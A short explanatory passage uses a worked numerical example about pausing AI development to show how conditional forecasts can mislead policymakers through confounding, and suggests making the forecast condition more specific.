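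Even two accurate conditional forecasts can mislead a government about whether to act. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe, and that a pause halves the risk of disaster, from 40% to 20% if AI is dangerous and from 2% to 1% if it is fairly safe. Developers pause 80% of the time if AI is dangerous but only 10% of the time if it is fairly safe. Pauses happen mostly when AI is dangerous, so the chance of disaster is 18% given a pause and 9% without one. A minister who compared these two numbers would wrongly conclude that pausing doubles the risk. To avoid this, forecasters have to make the condition more specific, for example by asking about a pause in a world where tests have already found a model dangerous.
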